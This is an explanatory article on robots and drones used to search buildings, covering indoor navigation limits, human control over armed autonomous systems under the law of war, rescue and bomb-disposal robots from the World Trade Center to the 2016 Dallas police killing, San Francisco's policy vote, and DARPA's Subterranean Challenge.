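# Military robots and AI drones that search buildings and attack threats inside them

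## Why buildings are dangerous to search and what machines do there

Building clearance is the military task of searching a building room by room until no threat remains inside. The threat may be leaking gas, a bomb wired to a staircase or a man with a rifle. Infantry have always done most of this work on foot. Since the early 2000s, armies and police forces have also sent in tracked robots that an operator drives from outside, small drones that find their own way from room to room and, more recently, drones that carry an explosive charge indoors. Soldiers use the word "neutralise" for disarming a bomb, capturing a person or killing one.

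The Pentagon wants more such machines. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, Sarah Pearson of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, says Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth wants to send "electrons, machines, fires, in the place of manpower". The news report also features a company that promises humanoid robots able to pick up a rifle, although its co-founder says people have been most excited so far about using them for aircraft maintenance.

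### The first person through the door

A doorway is narrow, everyone inside knows where it is, and anyone who comes through is briefly framed in it. Soldiers call it the fatal funnel. A defender can wait in a dark corner with his weapon already aimed, while the attacker has to step into view, find him, work out whether he is a threat and fire. The usual drill relies on speed, with four soldiers entering almost together and each covering a different part of the room.

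*New Equipment for Dismounted Urban Combat* (European Security & Defence, 2025) describes every corner and doorway as a potential ambush. It puts reconnaissance first among the needs of a unit entering a town, but walls prevent it. According to the Modern War Institute's *The Eight Rules of Urban Warfare*, attackers usually discover a defender's position when he opens fire, and even then they cannot tell whether civilians are with him. Through-wall radar has to be close to the wall, and the steel bars inside most concrete structures block it.

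The first person's chance of being hit when entering a room is less certain than soldiers' talk suggests. Richard Hooker, a retired US Army colonel, wrote in the Modern War Institute's *The Tyranny of Battle Drill 6* (2021) that the first man into an occupied room "usually gets shot in the face", but he gave no count. He cited the Second Battle of Fallujah, in Iraq in 2004, where US forces lost 95 dead and 560 wounded in a matter of days, "many while entering buildings". Hooker wanted ordinary infantry to give up the room-entry drill. He suggested that they instead surround a building and call the occupants out, wait for the enemy to move, or watch and strike from drones and helicopters. If all that failed, they could use explosives on the room.

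John Spencer and Rich Hinman replied the same month in the Modern War Institute's *Enter and Clear a Room*. They argued that heavy firepower works only if everyone in the building is a combatant, which soldiers cannot assume. Calling people out takes time and quiet surroundings, and shelling a building creates rubble that defenders can use as cover. In Fallujah, more than 90 percent of civilians had left before the battle, and the attackers used tanks and artillery on occupied houses. They still had to search over 30,000 buildings, and one hundred squads fought more than 200 firefights inside rooms. Those figures do not cover the same troops, so they cannot give a rate of firefights per building, but they suggest that soldiers went through a great many doors for each one with a gunman behind it, with no way of knowing which door that would be.

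A scouting machine could show soldiers what is in a room before they enter it. *Shield AI — Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone*, the Defense Innovation Unit's product page for a drone it paid to develop, attributes the deaths of both soldiers and "innocent civilians" to sending troops into rooms without information. The page is a buyer's statement of need and contains no casualty data, but the reasoning is plausible because a frightened soldier who has just come through a door has very little time to tell a gunman from a tenant.

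### Why ordinary drones fail indoors

Outdoors, an ordinary drone uses satellite signals to hold its position, and its pilot controls it by radio. Roofs and thick walls weaken both signals. In *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*, Cushman quotes Ryan Tseng, the president of the drone maker Shield AI, who compares the inside of a concrete building to a small battlefield under electronic attack, "where GPS and communications are anything but assured". Tseng's company sells a solution to this problem, but few engineers would dispute his description. Without satellite signals, a drone must use its own sensors to estimate its position while it maps the building, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). If it also loses radio contact, it must either stop or continue under the control of its own software.

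Those sensors have limits too. A camera needs light, and buildings under attack often have no power. Smoke and dust scatter light, and a drone's rotors stir up more dust. Laser scanners and time-of-flight cameras work in the dark because they emit their own infrared light and measure how far it travels before it reflects, but both work poorly around glass.

*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) explains why drones have trouble detecting glass. A pane reflects infrared light like a mirror, so only the rays that strike it squarely return to the camera. They appear as one small bright speck, and the rest of the pane looks like empty space, so the drone may fly into the glass. The team fitted a 280-gram quadcopter with a time-of-flight camera and an ultrasonic rangefinder, and wrote software that finds the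 speck and fills in the empty area around it as a solid surface. They then carried the drone by hand towards a pane. The software detected the pane 96 percent of the time when the drone faced it head-on with nothing behind the glass, but only 41 percent of the time at an angle of five degrees with objects behind it. The lower figure is probably more relevant to searching buildings, because rooms contain furniture and a drone will seldom meet a window head-on.

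Larger machines map glass better. In *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot found panes in its camera image and placed them on the map using laser returns from the surrounding frames. Over nine building-scale scenes and 2.1 kilometres of driving, the map covered 82 percent of the glass, against at most 61 percent for rival methods with the same type of camera, and 85 percent with a panoramic camera. The team also measured the opposite error, a wall on the map where there is only air, which could keep a search robot from entering a room.

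Stairs also make buildings hard to map. Many ground robots reduce a building to a single floor plan. *TravExplorer* (2026) points out that this lays the upstairs corridor on top of the downstairs one, so the same square may be open on one storey and blocked on the other. *RAEM* (2026), which concerns a four-legged robot, reports that scans of a stairwell are so sparse and broken that the software can lose the connection between the steps and the floor below, and that the robot may fall if it turns on the stairs. *LITE* (2025) avoids a full three-dimensional map by treating a building as flat floors joined by stairs and lifts. It also dismisses flying robots as unsuitable for interiors, but drones don't need to climb stairs, and the Pentagon has bought them for indoor use.

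A small quadcopter needs an open door because it cannot turn a handle. The Defense Innovation Unit says its drone can fly through doors "previously identified as closed", which seems to mean doors that somebody has since opened. The number of buildings is also a problem. The Modern War Institute notes that an attack on a city may involve hundreds of them over a long period, while a drone has a short battery life, costs money and needs people to run it.

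### Six steps, and which of them a machine can take

It helps to break building clearance into six steps, because machines have taken over some of them and not others:

1. **Enter:** get in through a door, a window or a hole in the wall.
2. **Map:** record rooms and stairs, and keep track of the parts that nobody has seen yet.
3. **Detect:** notice something that may matter, such as a warm shape or a wire.
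4. **Identify:** establish what it is: a rifle or a broom, a fighter or a tenant.
5. **Decide:** judge whether to use force, and what kind.
6. **Neutralise:** disarm the device, or capture or kill the person.

Entering and mapping a building are the easiest tasks to hand over to machines. *UniPilot* (2025) describes unarmed flying and legged robots that used sensors to explore underground spaces, a ship's cargo hold and an industrial tank without a prior map. Software can also detect people and objects, and automatic target recognition does part of the identification by labelling them in sensor data as possible targets. However, a label such as "person" or "rifle" does not settle whether the person holding the rifle may be attacked. Neutralising a threat is mechanically simple, since a robot steered by a person can carry an explosive charge to a door without any recognition software.

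A machine's ability to move by itself is a poor guide to how much control people have over its use of force. A drone may fly through an entire house by itself while a person makes every decision about force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the law of war, counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), although a mine cannot move. No human chooses the person who sets it off.

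### Three kinds of danger

What a machine should be allowed to do depends a good deal on what is in the room. A robot can measure hazards such as weakened floors, fire and toxic gas, and the usual response is to keep people out, shut off the source or prop up the ceiling. If the sensor is wrong, somebody may get hurt, but not because anyone chose to attack them.

Enemies plant explosive devices and may hide them to catch a searcher. Slow inspection with a camera and a mechanical arm works well against these devices. A robot can inspect a suspicious bag for an hour, and if the bag explodes, the army loses a robot. If a specialist mistakes a harmless bag for a bomb, the mistake mostly wastes time. An explosion can still kill people next door, so even when the threat is a bomb, someone has to find out who else is in the building.

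The strongest reason to send a machine in first is an armed person, who moves, hides and may fire back. But he may also surrender, be sitting among his family, or turn out to be a householder holding a tool. Knight, in *Back to the Future*, writes that walls make urban war complicated while "populations make it truly complex". A machine's success with bombs or gas leaks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do against people, because those tasks pose similar mechanical problems but don't require judging whether to attack someone.

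### Who decides at the bedroom door

A small drone might hover at the open door of a bedroom where someone is lying on the bed with a long object beside them.

If a soldier outside flies the drone all the way to the bedroom with a hand controller, the drone is remotely operated. He watches the screen, and if the drone carries an explosive charge, he alone decides whether to use it. If he instead presses a button at the front door and the drone finds the bedroom by itself, the drone is navigating autonomously. It then waits in the doorway while the soldier interprets the picture, and he still decides whether to use any charge it carries.

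A search drone may also carry a warhead and software that marks the figure on the bed as a target. With a human in the loop, the drone attacks only if a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it attacks unless the person watching stops it. If the operator is slow or distracted, the first drone waits and the second attacks. If the radio link drops, the first can only hover, but the person supervising the second can no longer stop it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that such systems may have to run at human speed, and that the user must understand both the weapon and the place where it operates. That understanding is hard to get inside an unknown house.

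An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that the person who activates the weapon does not know specifically whom or what it will strike, or precisely where or when. In the example, a soldier launches the drone at the front door, and the drone attacks the figure on the bed because its sensor data match a stored description of a target. The drone is still an autonomous weapon if a supervisor can stop it, and the ICRC notes that humans supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in use. If the soldier picks out the figure himself and the drone only locks on and flies the last few metres, it falls outside the ICRC's definition. Governments are still negotiating a legal definition at the United Nations.

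### What the law of war requires

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to whatever weapon soldiers use, and its duties fall on people. The duty of distinction allows them to attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting (and only while they do so), and military objects. A house is ordinarily a civilian object and loses its protection only while it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and an attack on it offers a definite military advantage. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty to which neither the United States nor Israel is a party, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and a long object beside a bed would not remove that doubt.

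Even when the target is lawful, the attack must be proportionate. A charge that kills a fighter may also kill children behind a thin partition. Commanders must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must judge this before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee. The duty of precaution also requires them to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A scouting drone could help them meet this duty because it can stay and look where a soldier would have to shoot or leave.

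It is unlawful to attack anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. A sleeping fighter is generally still a lawful target, but one unconscious from wounds is not, and the two may look the same on a drone's video. In a similar example from the ICRC, a soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands may look like one about to shoulder his weapon. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some states, including Belgium and France, read it as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to talk.

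The ICRC concedes that these judgements are difficult for people too. It objects to leaving them to an autonomous weapon because nobody intervenes after launch, so whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied in advance that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it runs, would be lawful. Armies can come close to that today because they typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. In a house, a soldier would have to be satisfied that every possible strike was lawful before the drone had seen who was in the rooms. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to ban them, but none exists. The argument has little force against a drone that only searches and sends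 back pictures, because a person can then judge what is in a room after seeing it.

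## Remotely driven robots from the World Trade Center to the Dallas police killing

Most of the small tracked robots that searched the World Trade Center rubble for survivors in September 2001 came from a Pentagon research programme or its contractors. The robot that police used to kill a man in Dallas in 2016 was a bomb-disposal machine from a different manufacturer. All of these robots were remotely operated. Popular accounts of armed robots often begin with the 2001 search and get the order wrong, saying that armies and police forces turned rescue robots into weapons over the next fifteen years.

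### Military robots on a rescue job

The usual example is PackBot, a tracked robot that a soldier can carry. It grew out of a 1998 contract between its maker, iRobot, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at the University of South Florida, led one of the robot teams in New York and kept the records for all of them. In *Trial by Fire*, Murphy (2004) writes that DARPA's programme sought robots small enough for one or two backpacks, intended for hostage rescue and military search and rescue, with civilian rescue as a clear second use.

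The same people worked on both rescue and military robots. John Blitch, an Army lieutenant colonel, took part in the rescue after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and then wrote a master's thesis on rescue robots, which Murphy co-supervised. He managed the DARPA programme until a few months before the attacks. After retiring from the Army, he directed the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, which brought the robots to New York. A year before the attacks, at a fire academy in Maryland, researchers had used a forerunner of PackBot to demonstrate software that detected skin colour, heat and movement, for what Murphy calls "victim (or intruder) detection". By 2004 rescue teams faced long waits for the models used in New York, partly because the US military wanted them for operations in towns.

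PackBot never went onto the rubble pile, although company histories and encyclopaedias say that it searched the ruins. The federal rescue teams turned it down because it was still obviously a prototype. According to Murphy, its operators took it unofficially into damaged buildings nearby for a few hours. In *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool*, David Platt, an Army bomb-disposal sergeant whose team arrived on 23 September, mentions only practice runs in an abandoned parking garage. Murphy disputes his account of the days before his team started work, and hers is probably more accurate because she was there then and he was not.

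### Eight holes in the rubble

Three models of robot searched between 11 and 21 September, while rescuers still hoped to find people alive. Two, made by Inuktun, were the size of a shoebox, weighed 4.5 kilograms and were designed to inspect pipes and air ducts. Each had a cable that carried power and video. The third, Solem, was a 15-kilogram radio-linked bomb-disposal robot that the US military had already used in Bosnia.

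Rescue teams called the robots out eight times in those eleven days and used them on four of the call-outs to inspect eight voids. The crew spent most of the remaining time waiting, and on one twelve-hour shift they searched for 13 minutes. The average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest took less than 25 minutes. The robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres, and they could enter holes that were too narrow or too hot for a person or a dog.

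The robots found no survivors, but they found many sets of human remains. Murphy counts the deployment as a success, mainly because the rescue workers accepted the robots. She ran one of the teams and may be biased, but she also gives a long and specific list of failures. A piece of metal jammed one robot's track, and another robot shed a track, probably because heat had softened the rubber. Paper filled many of the voids, and something blocked the camera for an average of 18 percent of each run. The robot Solem lost its radio link seven minutes into its only run. When the crew tried to haul it out, the safety rope broke, and they never got it back.

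Murphy's tapes also show how much a searcher can miss on a screen. One view from inside a hollow steel beam contained three sets of remains: a torso, a head and a hand. Several rescue team members watched the footage repeatedly at the site but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the head and the hand when they reviewed the tapes later. Platt also says the operators' greatest problem was recognising what the cameras showed, because dust covered everything and they couldn't tell which way was up when a robot hung from its cable. An army using a robot to look for a gunman would face the same difficulty, and the gunman may be hiding.

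Running one robot in the rubble took at least two people. One drove while the other handled the cable or rope, pulling on it about once a minute to keep it from tangling and often using it to help the robot over obstacles. Casper and Murphy (2003), in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*, studied how the crews and robots worked together. Murphy's centre later argued that two people were also needed because one has to steer while the other works out what is on the screen. In the later weeks, after the work shifted to inspecting the foundations, Platt often saw more than a dozen engineers, health officials and firefighters watching one robot's pictures.

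The unofficial trial in the damaged buildings was the most relevant to building clearance. The buildings were largely intact, which should have suited larger robots such as PackBot, but they were dark inside, and dust and mud from the sprinklers covered the floors. Closed doors stopped the robots, and PackBot could not climb all the way up a muddy staircase. Platt says that some robot crews had hoped to search whole floors of the surrounding buildings, but that human teams did this instead and were "better and faster at it".

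None of the robots navigated on its own. The Inuktun robots and Solem had no interface for a computer to control them, and PackBot had a computer but no software for autonomous navigation. Murphy thought navigation in rubble would be very difficult to automate, and she said rescue workers did not trust full autonomy. DARPA returned to the problem years later with a competition for robots that explore underground.

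### Bombs, caves and a reactor

PackBot went to Afghanistan in 2002, where soldiers used it to look into caves and bunkers. In Iraq it was used mainly to deal with roadside bombs, as was TALON, a heavier tracked robot from the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller. Crews had also used TALON in New York during the recovery work after 21 September.

A bomb-disposal robot lets a specialist do from a distance what he would otherwise do with his hands. He drives it up to the suspicious object and examines it through the cameras, and he can use the arm to open a bag or lift away rubbish. On PackBot he could add a sensor that detects traces of explosive in the air. If he decides the object is a bomb, he can pull its parts away with the gripper, or fire a jet of water that tears the wiring apart before the bomb can go off. He can also set a small charge beside it, back the robot away and blow up the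 bomb where it lies. When a radio signal might trigger the bomb, he can steer PackBot through a fibre-optic cable instead.

Carrying explosives was therefore routine for these robots. Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* notes that they often have charges for detonating suspected bombs. Placing a charge next to a person is mechanically the same task as placing one next to a bomb.

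Shay (2010), then a US Army lieutenant colonel studying at the Naval War College, reports in *Pandora's Box* that the US military had sent at least 6,000 ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, including more than 2,000 PackBots. Foster-Miller claimed that TALON had carried out about 20,000 bomb-disposal missions in the two wars. Shay repeats the common view that the robots saved countless lives. Nobody can know the number, but it's hard to doubt that it was large. In *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*, published by the US military's press service, DVIDS, a soldier who had used TALON in Iraq says that crews could often repair a blast-damaged robot and send it back out.

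Soldiers also sent the robots into buildings, tunnels and caves as what Shay calls a mechanical "point man", the soldier who walks in front. If nothing happened to the robot, the place was probably safe. If someone attacked it, the soldiers had found the danger and lost only a machine. Each robot needed its own operator, who had to stay within a few dozen yards of it in a town because walls weaken the radio signal. Operating one from the United States would fail because of the signal delay. Shay calculates that a signal relayed by satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way, so a robot moving at a slow walk would travel another 18 inches before an order to stop took effect. That could be enough to hit a bomb around a corner.

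Robot technology passed in both directions between rescue and military work throughout this period. PackBot, which the Pentagon had paid for and soldiers had used for nine years in two wars, returned to civilian emergencies in 2011, after the earthquake and tsunami in Japan wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. iRobot sent two of the robots, and operators used them to measure radiation and move debris in places where people could not safely go.

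### SWORDS in Iraq

The US Army's clearest attempt to arm one of these robots was SWORDS, which Strange Horizons describes as a standard TALON chassis with an off-the-shelf, remotely controlled gun mount bolted on. Foster-Miller's sales brochure, *Weaponized Talon*, offered a choice of weapons that included an M16 rifle, machine guns and a .50-calibre Barrett rifle. An operator up to half a mile away looked for a target through the robot's cameras and pressed a button to fire. The Washington Times (2005) reported that SWORDS would be the first armed robotic vehicle to see combat, and that officials wanted to distinguish it from the autonomous killers of science fiction.

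Three armed robots reached Iraq in the middle of 2007, each with an M249 light machine gun. The Army had approved 80, but according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), a shortage of money held up the rest. The three did very little there. In National Defense's *Armed robots sidelined Iraqi fight*, Foster-Miller's vice president Robert Quinn says senior Army leaders were uneasy about the safety of combat missions and had the robots placed in fixed positions. If a mobile weapon could not move, he asked, "then why not just put it on a tripod". *Gun-toting robots* adds that they stood behind sandbags and gives "involuntary movements" as one reason.

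The story of armed robots moving without commands grew as it was retold. Gizmodo's *Combat robots not being withdrawn from Iraq* reports the account of a spokeswoman for the maker, Foster-Miller, who counted three such movements. They were caused by a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backwards down a hill. She said all three happened before the robot passed its safety certification, and that the company had since fixed the wiring and soldering. She was defending her employer's product, but the faults she described were in the drive system, and none involved a robot choosing a target.

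SWORDS almost certainly never fired at anyone in Iraq. Shay quotes an official in the military's ground-robot office who told *Popular Mechanics* in 2008, while the robots were still in the country, that SWORDS had done surveillance and guard duty but "has not yet been used with this weapon in combat". Writing two years later, Shay says that the Army stopped the trial before the robots had fired a shot and never publicly explained what had happened. No account of a shooting has surfaced since. The robots' fixed positions also suggest that they never fired at anyone, though all this evidence is less complete than a full set of unit records would be.

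Shay thought the Army was right to stop, whatever its reasons. She argued that arming such robots would make violations of the law of war more likely, because soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan already found it extremely hard to tell who was a fighter. She also thought that armed robots would hurt the effort to win over the population and that they went against the military's professional ethic. Supporters could reply that a robot under fire could shoot back while its operator stayed out of danger, and that an operator who is not in danger has less reason to shoot too soon. Shay answered that protecting soldiers is not the only consideration, and that an unarmed robot could still scout.

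Meanwhile, soldiers had found a much cheaper way to arm a robot. Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* includes an account from Peter Singer, who studies military technology at the think tank New America. He said US troops in Iraq duct-taped an anti-personnel mine to a small surveillance robot called a MARCbot and drove it into an alley after an insurgent. He described them as "just troops working up a solution on the fly". His account rests on an interview from his research for a 2009 book on robots in war, and he did not say whether the insurgent died. If it is accurate, the troops used an armed robot against an enemy, which the SWORDS programme had not done.

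### Dallas, July 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old former Army reservist, opened fire on police officers at a demonstration in Dallas against police shootings of Black men. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. He then retreated into El Centro College, a community college in the city centre. Some radio reports put him in its parking garage, but DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) places him on the second floor, as does the journalist Jamie Thompson in her book about the night.

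By about ten o'clock, an hour after the first shots, the police tactical team (SWAT) had cornered him in an alcove off a hallway. *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020) follows Jeremy Borchardt, who specialised in getting the team through doors and walls, often with explosives. His colleagues stood behind plasterboard that bullets had already torn through, and they could see only a sliver of the hallway. Borchardt put one of the team's robots there as a sentry, a job roughly like the one PackBot had done in Iraq. Its camera let the officers pull back and still get a second or two of warning if Johnson came out.

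A negotiator talked with Johnson for about two hours. Police chief David Brown said Johnson laughed at the police, asked how many officers he had killed and told them he wanted to kill more. In CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016), Brown says he ordered the SWAT team to find a creative plan that would not expose another officer, and that they improvised one in 15 or 20 minutes.

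Thompson describes the options that Borchardt and the others discarded:

- **Tear gas:** many officers had come without masks, Johnson might have had one, and gas would probably have driven him out shooting.
- **Firing through the wall with .50-calibre rifles:** the team did not know exactly where he was, the building was full of police, and students or teachers might still have been inside.
- **Bringing down the ceiling or blowing through the floor:** the concrete and steel would have needed an enormous bomb.
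- **A robot with a shotgun:** the team had one with an arm that could hold the gun, but it was slow, and Johnson could probably have disabled it before it fired.

Borchardt then thought of a robot that a federal agency had lent the team a couple of months earlier. He had been using it to place small charges on doors so that no officer had to stand at the threshold. A larger charge would not need careful aim, because the robot only had to get close. He suggested a pound of explosive. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, was appalled at first, because the team normally measured its charges in grams. In a closed space, the blast wave would bounce off the walls and could injure the officers. If they withdrew far enough to be safe, Johnson might escape. Borchardt answered that the team already had authority to kill him, and that this "doesn't mean we have to shoot the guy". Hertel eventually agreed and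 told the team to start building, and to ask an explosives expert how much to use and how far to pull back.

Brown approved the plan. The officers fastened about a pound of C-4, a military explosive, to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. The robot was made by Remotec and was about the size of a lawnmower, according to KUT's *Dallas officers who killed July 7 gunman face no charges*. The officers drove it down the hallway to within a few feet of Johnson and detonated the charge, killing him. Experts who spoke to The Texas Tribune (2016) knew of no earlier case in which US police had killed someone with a robot.

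Borchardt proposed the method, Hertel agreed to it, Brown authorised it, and officers drove the robot and set off the charge. Software had no part in the decision. In PBS's *Robot delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first*, an expert named Blair compares the chain of command to the one for a police sniper, in which the officer answers for the shot and the commander for the order. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not bind the police, and it would not have prevented the attack if it had, because a person controlled every step. The officers did not redesign the bomb-disposal robot, which already had an arm, a camera and enough strength to carry a charge. SWAT teams already used robots to bring explosives to doors, and the officers changed the size of the charge and where they left it.

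Some of the team later told The Dallas Morning News how they got the robot so close to Johnson. According to iNFOnews, they had told him it was bringing him a phone. Police do use robots to carry phones and other supplies to barricaded people, but this works only if those people believe the police. A future gunman who knows about Dallas may shoot at the robot instead of picking up the phone. Nobody has measured that effect, and it may be small, but the trick gave barricaded people a reason to distrust the police.

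### Whether the police could have waited

The law of war generally lets a soldier attack an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment, but US police may kill only to stop someone who threatens death or serious injury. The argument over Dallas is therefore much more about how dangerous Johnson still was once SWAT had trapped him than about the robot.

Brown thought the answer was plain. In The Washington Times (2016), he says he would approve the same plan again, because Johnson was determined to hurt more officers and would have done so. KERA News (2018) reports that he said at a press conference, "This wasn't an ethical dilemma for me". The situation inside the building gives his view considerable support. Johnson had already shot sixteen people. Bullets went through the walls, and anyone sent down the hallway would very likely have died. According to the Dallas Observer, Johnson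 had also mentioned explosives during the standoff, which made it hard to argue that nobody was in immediate danger.

Critics replied that the police could have waited. Hertel himself had said, while arguing against the bomb, "We've got him contained now". The strongest reason for killing a gunman quickly is that officers must otherwise face him. A robot removes some of that pressure because it can watch a hallway all night, so on this view robots make it safer to leave a suspect alive as well as to kill him. But a sentry robot could not have stopped Johnson if he had rushed out, and Borchardt's main worry was that he would escape and kill again. The decision to use the bomb was probably defensible given what the officers knew, though people outside the department cannot check most of that information.

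A narrower criticism was that the police had improvised. In the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman, a new tactic* (2016), one expert calls the tactic highly risky and says police should not make it up and see how it goes. The article also recalls two earlier cases in which robots delivered tear gas. In Tennessee in 2011, a police robot set off a gas grenade in a trailer, which started a fire. The suspect escaped and surrendered two days later. In Albuquerque in 2014, a robot put gas into a motel room, and the man inside surrendered. The Intercept's *How the Dallas Police Used an Improvised Killer Robot to Take Down* (2016) also reports a worry that someone might hack a machine turned into a weapon so hastily, though there is no evidence that anyone tried to in Dallas.

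A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. Prosecutors in the county present every police shooting to a grand jury, so the referral did not mean that they suspected a crime. The jurors had to consider whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances, and their decision sets no rule for other police forces. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally*, the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, and those records would best show whether Johnson might still have surrendered.

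Civil liberties groups feared that other departments would follow. Several years later, the Dallas Observer found that this had largely not happened. It suggested cost as one reason, since the bomb-disposal robots of two nearby police forces had cost between $160,000 and $280,000. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because those forces had already bought their robots, and a department that owns one needs only an explosive charge and someone willing to give the order. Situations like the one in Dallas are also rare, and few police chiefs would want to defend such a killing.

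### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

San Francisco tried to decide in advance whether its police could use robots to kill. A 2021 California law requires police departments to get elected officials to approve their policies on military-style equipment, and the San Francisco police included their robots in a draft policy. On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to allow lethal use, but only when the risk to the lives of officers or the public was imminent and outweighed any other available option. A small number of senior officers would have had to authorise it.

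The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots, but they wanted to be able to send one with an explosive charge against a violent, armed suspect, as Dallas had done, in emergencies such as mass shootings. Opponents answered that a remotely operated weapon would make killing easier, that the police would be most likely to use it against Black residents and other minorities, and that a tool approved for the worst emergencies tends to be used in lesser ones. Both sides could cite Dallas. A written policy would have answered the complaint about improvisation, because senior officers would have known beforehand when they could use such a robot. It would also have turned something one department did once, under extreme pressure, into a standing option.

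After protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December. It barred the police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee. Police could still use the robots to inspect suspected bombs and look inside buildings.

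## DARPA's Subterranean Challenge and search without maps or reliable radio

The robots at the World Trade Center and in Dallas moved only when someone drove them through a cable or a radio link. From 2018 to 2021, DARPA ran the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots searched underground courses that their teams had never seen, often without radio contact. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari et al., 2022) puts the competition's cost at $82 million. DARPA wanted machines that could show soldiers and civilian rescuers a dangerous place before anyone entered it. The robots carried no weapons, and DARPA scored them only on what they found.

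### Forty objects in one hour

DARPA planned three events before the final. The first, in August 2019, used man-made tunnels with many branches and vertical openings. The second, in February 2020, used underground structures with several storeys and was the closest of the three to a building search. DARPA cancelled the third, planned for natural caves, because of the pandemic. CSIRO Data61, a leading team built around Australia's national science agency, then held its own cave event in northern Australia. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes that event.

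The final took place in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. Robots went down a sloping tunnel to an opening where separate passages led to tunnel, urban and cave sections. The organisers also hid surprises, including a mechanism that closed a passage behind a robot and an object that fell from the ceiling as a robot walked by.

The targets were everyday objects such as backpacks, drills, helmets, ropes and mobile phones, as well as gas-filled rooms and mannequins that stood in for survivors and were visible to a thermal camera. A team earned one point for each target if it named the type correctly and gave the position to within 5 metres. In the final, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects and could send only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. Four people could prepare the robots, but during the run only one of them, the supervisor, could see the robots' data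 and give them orders, whereas in 2001 a single robot had needed two people.

| Team | Robots | Points out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | Legged, flying, one wheeled | 23 (won the tiebreak) |
| CSIRO Data61 | Tracked, legged, flying | 23 |
| MARBLE | Legged, wheeled | 18 |
| Explorer | Wheeled, legged, flying | 17 |
| CoSTAR | Legged, wheeled, tracked, flying | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | Wheeled, tracked, legged, flying | 7 |
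| Coordinated Robotics | Wheeled, tracked, flying | 2 |
| Robotika | Wheeled | 2 |

CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, won $2 million because it scored its last point with a little over a minute left, before CSIRO Data61 scored its own last point with less than 30 seconds left.

The top two teams each missed 17 of the 40 objects. A longer search would presumably have found more, and the course was much harder than most houses. CERBERUS used all 45 of its reports, and 22 of them scored nothing, although a person had looked at each one before sending it. Some of those were probably second attempts at the same object. The result was impressive for exploration, but soldiers could not call a building clear after a search that missed about two in five objects.

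### How SLAM works and why it drifts

Every robot relied on SLAM to map the course and keep track of its own position. Adeleye (2023), in *Robotic Exploration for Mapping*, distinguishes this from exploration, which is the problem of deciding where to go next. A robot can do one well and the other badly. The CERBERUS robots used roughly the following steps:

1. **Estimate the motion.** Cameras, motion sensors and, on the legged robots, the joints of the legs give a first guess at how far the robot has moved in the last fraction of a second.
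2. **Match the new scan to the last one.** The software shifts and turns the new laser scan until its edges and flat surfaces line up with those in the previous scan. The size of that shift is a better estimate of the motion.
3. **Match the scan to the map.** The software lines the scan up with the nearby part of the map and adds whatever is new.
4. **Repeat, and accumulate drift.** Every match contains a small error. Each position builds on the one before it, so the errors add up, and the map slowly bends or stretches.
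5. **Correct the drift on returning to a known place.** When the software recognises somewhere the robot has already been, it compares the old position with the current estimate. It then spreads the difference back along the route. Engineers call this loop closure.

Scan matching works poorly in a smooth, straight tunnel because the walls look the same however far the robot has gone. The CERBERUS software detected when scans could not determine the robot's motion in a particular direction, and used the estimate from the other sensors for that direction. Ordinary cameras need light and visible texture, and some robots carried heat cameras as a further backup.

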